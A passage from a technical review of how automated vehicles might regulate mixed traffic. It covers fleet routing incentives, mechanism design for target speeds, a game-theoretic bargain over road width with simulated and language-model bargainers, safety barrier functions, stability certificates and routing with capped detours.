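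Even a fleet that wants to regulate has to keep its passengers on the slow road. A rider who alternates between the two roads averages 45 minutes, but could take over the controls and use the faster road, B, every day. Geffner and colleagues look for an arrangement that neither riders nor fleets would want to abandon when the same trip is repeated every day. If one fleet puts too many cars on B, the others route selfishly for several days, until that fleet has lost more than it gained.

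This works in Pigou's example if every fleet controls less than a quarter of the automated cars. No such arrangement exists if selfish routing would leave fewer than 75 per cent of the cars on B, because B would then take less than 45 minutes even during the punishment, and a cheat would still do better than the average rider. Competition therefore weakens each fleet's reason to regulate but makes the threat against cheats effective. The arrangement also requires that fleets can see how their rivals route their cars and care a good deal about the future, and that human drivers keep to fixed routes.

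The case for fleets is less clear on more complicated networks. *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports simulations in which optimal routing of a single automated fleet also helped ordinary vehicles, even when the fleet was small. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that traffic on parallel roads doesn't become less efficient as a coordinated fleet grows. But it cites earlier work in which fleets made traffic worse on networks with several starting points and destinations.

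A fleet may also care more about winning customers than about saving time. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, model drivers who can switch between choosing their own route and letting a fleet operator choose it. If people differ in how much they like automated driving, the operator attracts the most customers by varying its routing unpredictably from day to day. Its cars get a good average time because it knows which road will be congested. Independent drivers don't know this, so they have to leave much earlier to be sure of arriving on time. The result is theoretical and concerns a single origin and destination, but it shows that a large fleet can gain from making traffic worse for others.

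### A target speed set by a traffic authority

A public authority could also set the regulating car's speed directly. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) simulates this on a 314-metre ring, the same size as one where the physicist Shin-ichi Tadaki and colleagues had run an experiment with 10 to 40 real cars. Each simulated driver chooses the acceleration that best balances getting close to an ideal speed, about 10.5 m/s, against the risk of a collision in the next second or so. Shen and colleagues calibrated this behaviour on recordings from Sugiyama's 22 drivers, then found that the simulated traffic closely reproduced Tadaki's results, with waves persisting once there were 27 cars or more.

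The automated car follows the same rule as the human drivers, except that the authority sets its ideal speed according to how dense the traffic is. On a ring the density never changes, so the authority only has to choose one speed. With 30 cars on the ring, Shen and colleagues tried speeds in steps of 0.01 m/s and ran 100 simulations at each.

| Ideal speed of the automated car | What happens |
|---|---|
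| Above about 6.3 m/s | The car behaves like a human driver and the jam remains |
| Between about 2.5 and 6.3 m/s | The wave dissolves and average speed follows the chosen value |
| Below about 2.5 m/s | Traffic is fairly even, but everyone crawls |

The authority maximises the average speed minus ω times the gap between the fastest and slowest car, where ω sets how much smoothness matters. For moderate values of ω, the best choice is always just below 6.3 m/s. If ω is very large, the best choice falls to zero, because the gap is zero when all the cars are stationary. One automated car raised the average speed by 5.6 per cent (36 cars) to 20.5 per cent (28 cars) and cut the speed gap by 54 to 82 per cent. More automated cars increased the gains.

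The best setting is very close to the point where the jam returns. An authority that aimed slightly too high would lose the whole benefit, so in practice it would have to accept a somewhat lower speed. FollowerStopper had the same problem on the Arizona ring.

Shen and colleagues use "Pareto improvements" to mean that average speed and smoothness both improve. They don't compare outcomes for individual vehicles, but on a single-lane ring the regulating car gains as much speed as the others, so its owner needs no payment. This might not be true on a motorway.

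In the main version of the design, the owner cannot opt out and receives no compensation. The authority overrides the automated car's preferred speed, while human drivers respond as they like. Shen and colleagues describe their approach as mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. Economists in that field usually also require that people be willing to take part.

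Shen and colleagues also suggest roadside signs that show the recommended speed for drivers with adaptive cruise control to adopt, but concede that this relies on "unproven willingness". In the road tests near Nashville, drivers mostly chose the setting that kept them closest to the speed of the surrounding traffic, which is slight evidence against that willingness. Krügel and Uhl's German survey is more encouraging, but none of its participants had to ride in the slower car.

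Their remaining proposal is an advisory speed for every vehicle, automated or not, which the authority would enforce. This gave the largest gains in the simulations, and because it applies to everyone, it puts no owner at a disadvantage to drivers who don't take part. But it depends on compliance, and drivers on Interstate 24 often ignored the variable speed limits.

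## Do self-interested vehicles end up helping traffic anyway?

Automated cars that act only to increase their own speed can, in theory, make everyone faster if they follow one another more closely than they follow human drivers. Sorting the two kinds of car into separate lanes then saves road space, which both kinds can share. Researchers call it collective rationality when self-interested vehicles settle into an arrangement that is better for every class of vehicle. If this happened reliably, nobody would have to persuade or pay owners to regulate traffic. The evidence is limited to a mathematical game, 45 minutes of motorway recordings and two computer experiments.

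### A bargain over road width

Li, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Equilibrium modeling of mixed autonomy traffic flow based on game theory*, treat mixed traffic as a game between two players, one representing all the human drivers and the other all the automated cars. Each player bids for a share of the road's width, p1 for the human drivers and p2 for the automated cars, to get the highest speed it can.

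- If the two bids add up to 1 or less, they fit side by side. Each class drives in its own part of the road, at the speed its density there allows. This is the two-pipe state.
- If the bids add up to more than 1, the classes mix, and everyone drives at the same speed, u*. This is the one-pipe state.

A class gains from separation only if its own part of the road lets it drive faster than u*. Its minimum share, p1* or p2*, is the width it would need on its own to drive at exactly u*. To find it, one divides the density of that class on the whole road by the density at which its vehicles would drive at u* if they had the road to themselves. The width left over is the cooperation surplus:

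s = 1 − p1* − p2*

If s is positive, both classes can be faster apart than together. They can divide the surplus in many ways, and the split factor λ is the part that goes to the first class:

p1 = p1* + λs

p2 = p2* + (1 − λ)s

Earlier theories of mixed traffic mostly fixed in advance how vehicle classes divide the lanes. One from 2008, for instance, assumed that lorries crowd into as few lanes as they can without losing speed and leave the rest to cars. In the bargaining game, the division follows from each class's preferences.

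### Where the surplus comes from

The surplus depends on how much room drivers leave behind different kinds of vehicle. Let A be the average spacing that human drivers keep in mixed traffic, as a multiple of the spacing they keep behind other human drivers at the same speed. Let B be the same multiple for automated cars, measured against their spacing behind other automated cars. In the mixed state, the two classes together fill the road, so

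A × p1* + B × p2* = 1.

Suppose that a lane has 30 human-driven and 30 automated cars per kilometre, and that both classes have the same relation between speed and spacing when they follow their own kind. Human drivers leave the same space behind every vehicle, so A is 1. An automated car behind another automated car keeps only 0.8 of the spacing that it keeps behind a human driver, which means that it keeps 1.25 times its normal spacing behind a human. In random order, half the automated cars follow a human, so B is the average of 1 and 1.25:

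p1* + 1.125 × p2* = 1

The two minimum shares are equal because the classes are equally numerous and have the same speed relation. Each is 1 ÷ 2.125, or about 0.471, so together they take up about 94.1 per cent of the road and leave a surplus of about 5.9 per cent.

In the mixed lane, one car in four is an automated car following a human driver, and each of these cars leaves a quarter more space than usual. Separating automated cars from human-driven ones saves most of this extra space by removing nearly all such pairs.

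If automated cars kept the same spacing behind every vehicle, B would also be 1. The two minimum shares would then add up to 1 and the surplus would be zero, so changing the order of the cars would save nothing, however selfish or generous they were.

On the Dutch motorway curve used earlier, the mixed traffic in this example drives at 19.6 km/h. The table shows the results after separation for different splits of the surplus.

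| Human drivers' part of the surplus | Human drivers (km/h) | Automated cars (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 65% | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| All | 25.4 | 19.6 |

An equal split frees only 5.9 per cent of the road but makes everyone 15 per cent faster, because speed is very sensitive to density in heavy traffic.

The surplus depends on the product of the two classes' shares of traffic, so it is largest when they are equally numerous. In this example it would be 4.5 per cent if 25 or 75 per cent of cars were automated, but only about 0.7 per cent if 3 per cent were. In the Nashville test, at most about 3 per cent of cars were regulating traffic. Sorting therefore cannot replace wave-damping in the early years of automation, when a long line of cars may include only one automated car.

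It also requires a car that distinguishes between the vehicles it follows. Ordinary adaptive cruise control keeps the gap its driver has selected, whatever vehicle is in front. Such cars would have no surplus to share unless human drivers treated them differently from other cars.

### A good outcome and a bad one

Both states can be stable. Li and colleagues show that their game has two types of Nash equilibrium, meaning outcomes where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. One type is always Pareto efficient, meaning that neither class can do better without the other doing worse.

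The separated state in the example is an equilibrium. If each class has half the road and the automated cars bid for more, the two bids add up to more than the whole road, the classes mix, and everyone slows from 22.5 to 19.6 km/h. If the automated cars bid for less, they crowd into a narrower space. The same is true for the human drivers.

The mixed state is an equilibrium too, even though both classes are slower in it. Suppose each class bids for the whole road. If only the human drivers lower their bid to a half, the total is still 1.5 and nothing changes. Both classes would have to lower their bids at once. A positive surplus is necessary but not sufficient for collective rationality, and self-interest alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players choose. Li and colleagues propose a speed policy that leads to an efficient equilibrium in every traffic regime of their model, but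 somebody has to impose it or build it into the cars.

Another difficulty is that the players are whole classes, whereas in real traffic each vehicle chooses its own lane. Suppose human drivers receive 65 per cent of the surplus, so that their lanes move at 23.4 km/h and the automated cars' lanes at 21.6 km/h. The automated cars as a class have no reason to bid for more, but any one of them would go faster in the human drivers' lanes and would hardly slow anybody by moving there. If enough of them moved, the classes would be mixed again. Only the split that gives both classes the same speed removes this incentive, and even then no car has a reason to stay in its own class's lanes.

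### Cars and lorries on Interstate 80

*Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2024) was the first attempt to find this behaviour on a real road. It studied human drivers of cars and trucks, with no automated vehicles, using recordings of 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. It covered only the three middle lanes, where drivers could choose lanes freely, and left out the carpool lane and the lanes next to the ramps.

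They worked in four steps:

1. They fitted curves of speed against density for cars behind cars, cars behind trucks, trucks behind cars and trucks behind trucks.
2. For a snapshot of the road every half second, they calculated the speed u* at which both classes would travel if fully mixed.
3. They counted a snapshot as cooperative if the surplus was positive, neither class was slower than u* and at least one was faster.
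4. For the cooperative snapshots, they looked for the split factor that best reproduced the observed speeds.

At the same speed, cars kept about 2.2 times as much space behind trucks as behind other cars, while trucks followed cars much more closely than they followed other trucks. Chen and colleagues suggest that trucks follow cars closely because truck drivers sit higher and can see past a car.

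Chen and colleagues classed 13.83 per cent of the instances as cooperative, with an average surplus of 0.15. Cars received 81 per cent of the surplus and trucks 19 per cent, although there were 1,401 cars and only 39 trucks. Counting a truck as one and a half cars, trucks' share of the surplus was 4.8 times their share of the traffic, and cars' share was 0.84 times theirs. Chen and colleagues think that the size and weight of trucks may let them claim space more aggressively. They also convert the surplus into 330 extra vehicles an hour per lane, which they calculated as 15 per cent of an assumed capacity of 2,200 and did not observe.

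The surplus is hard to reconcile with the published equation. Trucks that follow cars closely gain from mixing, which reduces the surplus, so only cars that no longer have to follow trucks add to it. If trucks make up a share f of the vehicles, the average spacing multiple for cars is A = 1 + 1.21f, and the surplus can't exceed (A − 1)/A. Trucks made up 1.85 per cent of the vehicles in these lanes, so the surplus can't exceed about 2 per cent. A surplus of 15 per cent would need about one truck in every seven vehicles. Unless the calculation differed from the published description, the reported surplus is several times too large, and the 81 to 19 split divides a quantity that may be close to zero.

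The count of cooperative snapshots is also uncertain, because the calculated speed u* contains errors. The fitted curves missed the measured speeds by 2 to 8 mph on average, and the truck curve is based on only three pairs of trucks. If there were no cooperation, each class were equally likely to be measured above or below u*, and the two errors were independent, both classes would appear faster than u* in a quarter of the snapshots. Error alone could therefore easily produce the observed 13.83 per cent. The recordings support the game's assumption that spacing depends on the vehicle ahead, at least for cars behind trucks, but they are weak evidence that drivers then sort themselves in a way that benefits both classes.

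### Automated cars that are rewarded for their own speed

In the same 2025 study that criticises regulators for sacrificing their own utility, Chen and colleagues then tested the idea with simulated automated cars on a three-lane ring road 1,000 metres long. The 12 scenarios combined four densities, from 15 to 43 vehicles per kilometre of lane, with 25, 50 or 75 per cent of vehicles automated. They left out fully congested traffic, where, according to the game, mixing is more likely to be the efficient outcome.

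A standard formula controlled every vehicle's speed and following distance. The learned software decided only whether an automated car should move left, move right or stay in its lane, using the positions, speeds and types of the vehicles within 100 metres. Each car's reward was

(weight × own speed) − (penalty for changing lane).

Human drivers changed lanes according to the simulator's built-in rules. In the baseline, automated cars followed those rules too, so the comparison isolates the effect of the learned lane choices. The minimum headways were 1.5 seconds for a human driver behind any vehicle, and for an automated car, 1.25 seconds behind a human and 1 second behind another automated car. The ratio of the last two is 0.8, as in the worked example.

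The table sets the gains in peak flow beside the surplus in the simplified example.

| Automated share | Surplus in the worked example | Gain in peak flow (vehicles per hour per lane) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5% | 90 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 130 |
| 75% | 4.5% | 98 |

The pattern fits the theory well. The gain is largest at equal shares and about a quarter to a third smaller on either side. Its size is also about right if a lane's capacity is around 2,200 vehicles an hour, since a gain of 130 vehicles an hour would be 5.9 per cent.

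The cars also sorted themselves to some extent. In one run with 75 per cent automated cars, the two classes started evenly mixed, but by the end the automated cars had mostly taken the left and middle lanes and formed close-following groups, while the human drivers had gathered in the right lane and part of the middle one. Automated cars changed lanes less often than in the baseline, and human drivers more often. Chen and colleagues measured this sorting in all the scenarios and found a correlation of 0.53 with the surplus that the game predicts, so sorting accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in that surplus.

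To estimate who benefited, they fitted the split factor to the simulated speeds, and the best fit gave human drivers 64.84 per cent of the surplus. They suggest that people in automated cars already benefit in other ways, such as having time to work, and are less inclined to seek further gains on the road. That can't explain the simulated result, because the software's reward included only speed and lane changes. A likelier explanation is that the penalty for changing lanes kept automated cars in their lanes, while human drivers moved freely to whichever lane was faster.

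### How selfish were the cars, and did they gain?

The lane-change penalty makes this a slightly imperfect test of pure self-interest. Chen and colleagues write that the reward reflects the car's goal of driving fast while "considering the external impacts of lane changes on the surrounding traffic". A lane change disturbs two lanes, so a car that avoids unnecessary ones also helps the vehicles around it. The penalty therefore builds some consideration for others into the reward, as the weighted objectives described earlier do, but much more crudely. Part of the gain in flow may come from calmer lane changing rather than from sorting.

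Repeating the experiment with the same headway behind every vehicle would separate the two effects. The game predicts no surplus in that case, so any remaining gain would have to come from the lane-change penalty.

The outcome was also not strictly a Pareto improvement. Chen and colleagues compared the average speed of each class with its speed in the baseline. Human drivers lost at most 1 per cent in any scenario, while the automated cars lost up to 4 per cent, which the study equates with up to 1.5 mph. On a 20-minute trip, a 4 per cent lower speed adds 50 seconds, about the same as the 54 seconds that the regulating car lost to cut-ins in the earlier motorway example. In the scenarios where the automated cars lost speed, cars trained to pursue their own speed ended up a little slower than cars that followed the simulator's ordinary rules.

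Chen and colleagues attribute the small losses to variation that the learned control introduces into a closed ring, and consider them acceptable. They may be right, since the worst loss was 4 per cent and many scenarios did better. But with that tolerance, a car that deliberately regulates traffic could give up 4 per cent of its speed and still pass the test. The study was meant to distinguish self-interested cars from deliberate regulators, and this test can't do that.

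The fitted split cannot show such losses because it ranges only from 0 to 1, so a class can receive none of the surplus but never a negative share. The 64.84 per cent split is the one that fits the results best within a model where nobody loses. Its average error was about 3 (presumably in mph), whereas an equal split in the worked example makes each class only 1.8 mph faster.

"Equilibrium" has a weaker meaning in this experiment than in the game, where it means that no driver could gain by driving differently. Chen and colleagues treated traffic as having reached equilibrium once speeds and spacings had stayed nearly constant for 20 seconds, then measured the next ten minutes. A ring full of altruists could be just as steady, even if some of them could gain by driving more selfishly. A direct test would retrain one of the trained cars while holding the others' behaviour fixed, and see whether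 it found a faster way to drive. If it did, the arrangement would depend on cars driving slower than they could, which a selfish owner has no reason to accept.

That test matters because all the automated cars shared one neural network, on the assumption that they belonged to one company. Each car received its own reward, but the network learned from the whole fleet's experience. Cars trained this way can easily develop a common habit, like keeping to the left, that cars running different manufacturers' software might not. Chen and colleagues leave competing manufacturers for future work.

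The peak-flow gains are also somewhat uncertain, because each measurement covers only 250 metres of road for eight seconds. Near the density of peak flow, there are roughly 20 vehicles on that stretch across the three lanes, so one more car in the measurement with the highest flow changes the result by about 5 per cent, nearly as much as the largest gain. However, the gains appeared at all three shares of automated vehicles, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

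### Two language models bargain for the road

A game between classes assumes that somebody bargains for each class. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) used language models as the bargainers. One copy of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, represented all the automated cars, and another represented all the human drivers. The study ran 1,080 negotiations across 45 combinations of traffic densities.

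In each round, both models publicly stated what share of the road they claimed. If the claims added up to 1 or less, each side received its claim. Otherwise they tried again, for up to five rounds, and every round after the first cut the value of the final share by 10 per cent. If they never agreed, the road was divided between the two classes in proportion to their densities. Each model was instructed either to be aggressive and get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division. In half of the negotiations, the models also received basic facts about traffic, such as the larger safety gaps that human drivers need. The table gives the results for that half.

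| Instructions | Agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
| Only the human drivers' model fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
| Only the automated cars' model fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

Agreement was hardest when the two classes were equally dense. Two aggressive models agreed in only one of 15 such negotiations, compared with 42 of 120 at unequal densities. This is awkward for collective rationality because the surplus in the worked example is also largest at equal densities.

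Zhou and colleagues count a negotiation as efficient if the two sides agree and together claim more than 80 per cent of the road. Only 72.59 per cent of the negotiations between fair models were efficient, because fair bidders sometimes left road unclaimed. Aggressive models used the road efficiently in 42 of the 43 cases where they reached an agreement, but they agreed so rarely that only 31 per cent of all their negotiations were efficient.

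Giving the models facts about traffic didn't always help. When only the human drivers' model was told to be fair, leaving out the facts raised agreement from 54.81 to 70.37 per cent. With the facts, that model argued that a fair share for human drivers had to include their larger safety gaps. When both models were told to be fair, the facts raised the proportion of efficient outcomes from 56.30 to 72.59 per cent.

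Some of the breakdowns happened because a model bargained poorly even for its own side. In one negotiation, automated cars had a density of 0.7 and human drivers 0.2. In the last round, the automated cars' model lowered its claim to 0.65. The human drivers' model could have closed the deal by claiming 0.35, but it claimed 0.50, and the fallback rule then gave the human drivers two ninths of the road, or 0.22. A perfectly rational player would have taken the 0.35, so the low rate of agreement between aggressive models is better evidence about this model than about self-interest in general.

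The experiment also differs from real traffic. The payoff is a share of road, speeds aren't modelled, and failing to agree leads to an orderly proportional division rather than the mixing in Li and colleagues' game. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for equilibrium and used a single language model, and they don't suggest that real vehicles would negotiate in words. The results still illustrate the gap in the theory, because two-thirds of the aggressive pairs failed to agree even though both sides could see that an agreement was available and that delay would leave them worse off.

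### Rival accounts

All the work on collective rationality described here comes from overlapping teams. Li, Chen and Zhang produced the game, the motorway study and the ring-road study, and Chen and Li wrote the language-model study with Zhou. Nobody outside these teams has confirmed the results in a comparable experiment.

In Song's model of cut-ins, by contrast, human drivers lower the road's capacity by exploiting the caution of automated cars. The added friction is proportional to the product of the human-driven and automated shares of traffic, because each exploitative cut-in involves one vehicle of each kind. The surplus in the bargaining game depends on the same product, so the potential gain from sorting and the opportunities for exploitation are both greatest when the two kinds of car are equal in number.

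Song's human drivers don't sort themselves into lanes, and the human drivers on Chen and colleagues' ring follow standard lane-changing rules that don't single out automated cars for aggressive cut-ins. Sorting would give drivers fewer chances to cut in, because the two classes would meet less often. But if drivers began cutting in before sorting took hold, the automated cars might never form the close-following groups that create the surplus. Each model assumes the behaviour that produces its result, so finding out which effect would be stronger requires observing real traffic.

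Self-interest looks worse in route choice than on the ring road. Psarou and colleagues trained selfish automated cars, which travelled faster at the expense of human drivers in both cities and at every share of automated cars they tested.

The results probably differ because the gains come from different sources. On the ring, automated cars that group together take up less road, which leaves more for everyone. In the routing experiments, they gain by choosing better among existing streets, and a car that moves to a quicker street slows the people already on it. Large fleets are a partial exception, since the selfish fleet in Jamróz and colleagues' two-road simulation helped human drivers once it was big enough for its own cars to slow each other down.

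## Can anyone guarantee that both the vehicle and the traffic gain?

No one can yet guarantee that both gain. Engineers can prove that a regulating car keeps a safe gap, that a disturbance dies out along a line of cars, or that a routing plan lowers total travel time. Each proof makes its own assumptions about human drivers, and none ensures that the people in the regulating car lose nothing. Self-interested cars don't guarantee this either, because collective rationality is only one of the outcomes their traffic may settle into.

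### What the guarantee would have to state

Let π be the way the regulating vehicles drive, π₀ the ordinary driving it replaces, and h the behaviour of the human drivers. A guarantee has to name the set H of human behaviours that it covers. For every h in H, three statements must then be true:

1. No regulating vehicle causes a collision.
2. The system objective improves: J(π, h) < J(π₀, h).
3. Every regulating vehicle i meets its participation constraint: U_i(π, h) ≥ U_i(π₀, h).

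As before, J is a cost such as total travel time. U_i here includes any payment to the owner.

The third statement compares regulating with a world in which nobody regulates. An owner who decides every morning whether to switch the function on faces a different comparison, because the other cars will regulate anyway:

U_i(π, h) ≥ U_i(π without vehicle i, h).

In Pigou's example, the automated cars sent along road A meet the original constraint but fail the stricter one, because any one of them could save 18 minutes by switching roads.

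In the table, "tests" means that researchers measured the outcome in simulations or on the road without proving it.

| Family of method | No collisions | Traffic gains | Regulating vehicle no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned or learned wave damping | Tests | Tests | Ignores |
| Control theory for one car on a ring | Tests | Proves that small waves can die out | Ignores |
| Safety filters (control barrier functions) | Proves, for the car itself | Tests | Ignores |
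| Predictive control from recorded data | Tests, with minimum gaps built in | Tests | Ignores |
| Learned controllers with a stability certificate | Ignores | Proves that disturbances stay bounded | Ignores |
| Weighted objectives | Tests | Tests | Tests, and often finds a loss |
| Routing with capped detours | Ignores | Proves | Caps planned detours, tests actual times |
| Tolls with refunds | Ignores | Proves, if every driver pays | Proves only in simple examples |
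| Self-interested vehicles | Ignores | Proves in a game, tests in simulation | Proves for whole classes, not for each vehicle |

### Barrier functions that keep the car safe

A control barrier function is a safety margin that the software never allows to become negative. The simplest one in Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, is

M = gap − τ × own speed,

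which is zero when the gap equals τ seconds of driving. The software accepts an acceleration only if

rate of change of M ≥ −κ × M,

where κ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't shrink at all. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never has a negative one.

The gap changes at the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own speed, so the condition puts a ceiling on acceleration:

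acceleration ≤ (speed of car ahead − own speed + κ × M) ÷ τ.

Suppose τ is 1 second, κ is 1 per second, and the car drives at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 metres. M is then 5 metres. Behind a car at 17 m/s, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Behind a car at 12 m/s, it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. A wave-damping controller proposes an acceleration, and the filter replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

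Yu and colleagues prove that the regulating car stays safe however the driver ahead behaves, but their proof puts no limit on how hard the car can brake. If a car travelling at 5 m/s moved in 25 metres ahead, their formula would require braking at 10 m/s², while the cars in their simulations can brake at only 7 m/s². Recent work addresses this limitation. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) covers connected lines of cars, and *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) combines safety and string stability in a single cruise controller.

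The drivers behind are harder to protect, because the regulating car affects their gaps only through their own reactions. Yu and colleagues add the condition that each follower's safety margin be at least as large as the regulating car's. This can conflict with the car's own safety, since braking for the car ahead may shrink the gap to the driver behind. The software therefore treats the followers' margins as soft limits, which it can break at a penalty, but never relaxes the limit on its own margin. It gives up wave damping before it breaks the followers' limits. The guarantee thus covers collisions with the car ahead, while the evidence for a traffic gain comes from simulations of a single lane with connected followers.

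Safety proofs can also require more road space. In *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles*, Liu, Ma and Kumar (2018) prove that mixed traffic stays collision-free if human drivers keep a prescribed distance. They assume that people brake less hard than automated cars can. An automated car with a person driving behind it must therefore leave enough room to stop at the gentler human braking rate, even if the car ahead brakes at full strength.

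At 30 m/s, with braking limits of 5 m/s² for people and 8 m/s² for automated cars, the regulating car would need 90 metres to stop and the car ahead about 56. The minimum gap is the difference, 34 metres, apart from small terms for reaction time and a fixed reserve. Liu, Ma and Kumar warn that provably safe automated cars might lower a road's throughput below that of all-human traffic, because people follow more closely than provable safety allows. They suggest using platoons of automated cars to recover the space.

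*Merging control in mixed traffic with safety guarantees* (Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule that guarantees safe merging without any model of how people drive. An automated car may merge only ahead of another automated car, or where the next vehicle is far enough back to pose no conflict. Otherwise, it gives way. In simulation, the rule did better on average than the usual practice of letting the closest vehicle go first, at every share of automated cars, because grouping automated cars reduced hard braking. But an automated car that regularly gives way to human drivers may still lose time.

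A plan that relies on predicting human drivers also needs a safety filter. *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2023) predicts their behavior with a standard car-following model and adds a barrier function because real drivers may deviate from that model. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) reports better traffic flow and energy efficiency than with first-come, first-served merging, but only in simulations where every vehicle is automated and connected.

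### Certificates for the line behind

Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid modelling human drivers by using predictive control from recordings, which they tested on miniature cars. They still assume that each driver's behaviour is fixed, that the traffic behaves linearly near its steady speed, and that the recordings are varied enough. The last condition sets a minimum length for the recordings. If the software uses 20 past steps and predicts 50 steps ahead for five cars, one of them automated, it needs at least 239 recorded steps, or only about 24 seconds at ten steps a second.

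A harder problem is that the recording describes those particular cars, so if one leaves and another takes its place, the data no longer describe the line the software is controlling. The controller's calculation includes collision limits, but they protect the cars only as far as its predictions are right.

*Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, if its control problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. This means that a controller that starts with a permitted action will always have one, but it doesn't guarantee that those actions leave every car better off.

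A learned controller is a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to analyse directly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train a second set of networks alongside it to serve as a certificate. Each car i gets a function V_i, which is zero when the car has its intended speed and spacing and grows as it departs from them. The certificate must satisfy

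V_i at the next step ≤ weighted sum of V now, for car i and its neighbours + ψ × disturbance,

where the weights add up to at most 1 − ε, and ε is between 0 and 1. Let V be the largest of all the V_i. Each step then multiplies V by at most 1 − ε and adds at most ψ times the largest disturbance, d. In the long run V can't exceed ψ × d ÷ ε. The number of cars doesn't appear in this limit, so a longer line can't make the disturbance grow without bound.

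They check the condition with a verifier, a program that examines a whole range of situations instead of a sample. When it finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and train again. Two rounds were enough for the line of cars. They then applied speed disturbances with a period of 15 seconds and measured the largest ratio of one car's speed error to that of the car ahead.

| Controller | Disturbance of 4 m/s | Disturbance of 7 m/s |
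|---|---|---|
| Learned, without certificate | 1.001 | 4.606 |
| Earlier certified method, without string stability | 0.995 | 1.116 |
| Learned, with the new certificate | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The uncertified controller shows why a proof is useful. It seemed almost harmless in the smaller test but made the larger disturbance more than four times worse. But a ratio of 0.993 is barely below 1. Even if every car had that ratio, it would take about a hundred cars to halve a wave.

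The proof also requires a limit on how abruptly each driver's response can change, which Zhou and colleagues assume is known. It further requires that each vehicle keep following the same one, so it doesn't cover cut-ins. Barrier functions can also be added to learned controllers, as in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), but a safe action may not benefit traffic or the owner.

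### Capping each traveller's detour

Routing comes closest to a participation constraint. In *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002) let a planner minimise total travel time using only routes that aren't much longer than the shortest one, where a route's length is its travel time in the user equilibrium. With a tolerance of 1.02, the planner may use routes up to 2 per cent longer than the shortest.

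The planner's pattern can't be worse for traffic than the user equilibrium. Everyone already takes a shortest route in that equilibrium, so it satisfies any cap, and the planner chooses the best of all patterns that do. The result assumes that every driver follows the instructions and that traffic is steady.

The table gives their results for Neukölln, a district of Berlin, compared with the user equilibrium.

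| Routing | Total travel time | Increase in travel time that 99% of travellers stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 1.02 | −5.9% | 7.2% |
| Tolerance 1.05 | −7.3% | 9.9% |
| System optimum, no cap | −8.6% | 19.7% |

The tightest cap in the table keeps about two thirds of the possible gain. Under this cap, around 80 per cent of travellers had shorter trips than in the user equilibrium, and 0.3 per cent had trips more than 10 per cent longer, compared with 4.6 per cent at the system optimum. These figures include some numerical error, since the last column gives 5.3 per cent for the computed user equilibrium, where the exact value is zero. The participation constraint fails for some of the remaining travellers.

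A cap on planned trip length does not firmly limit the time someone actually spends on the road, because it applies to travel times in the old traffic pattern, and those change when the planner moves traffic. For the whole of Berlin, a tolerance of 1.01 left 1 per cent of travellers with trips at least 91 per cent longer than in the user equilibrium. With a looser tolerance of 1.05, that figure was 6 per cent instead of 91. The result at 1.01 is probably a fault of the calculation, which stopped within half a per cent of the optimum, because total travel time came out slightly above the user equilibrium, and the proof rules that out for an exact solution.

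The obvious remedy is to cap the travel times people experience. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) explains that finding the best traffic pattern under such a cap is generally intractable when travel time doesn't rise linearly with traffic. The permitted patterns then don't form a convex set, so a mixture of two permitted patterns may not be permitted, and standard methods can fail to find the best one. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (2002) studies Jahn and colleagues' cap instead and shows that it gives efficient and fair results when the planner measures routes by equilibrium times.

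Without a cap, the losses can be severe. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden introduced a measure called user-equilibrium unfairness, the ratio of a traveller's time under the planner's routing to their time in the user equilibrium. Nobody loses if this ratio is at most 1 for everyone. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) gives its maximum at the system optimum as 2 if delay rises linearly with traffic, and 5 if delay rises with the fourth power of traffic.

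A variation on Pigou's roads shows how this happens. If road A takes 1.9 hours instead of one, while road B still takes x hours, everyone chooses B and needs an hour. The system optimum sends 5 per cent of drivers along A, which lengthens their trips by 54 minutes. The average trip falls to 0.9975 hours, a saving of nine seconds.

Su and colleagues also propose capping average unfairness, the ratio of the average trip to the fastest. In all but one comparison on four real road networks, this cap allowed lower total travel times than a cap on the worst trip. But it protects individuals less. In the example with the 54-minute detour, average unfairness is 1.05, so a 5 per cent cap would permit the detour.

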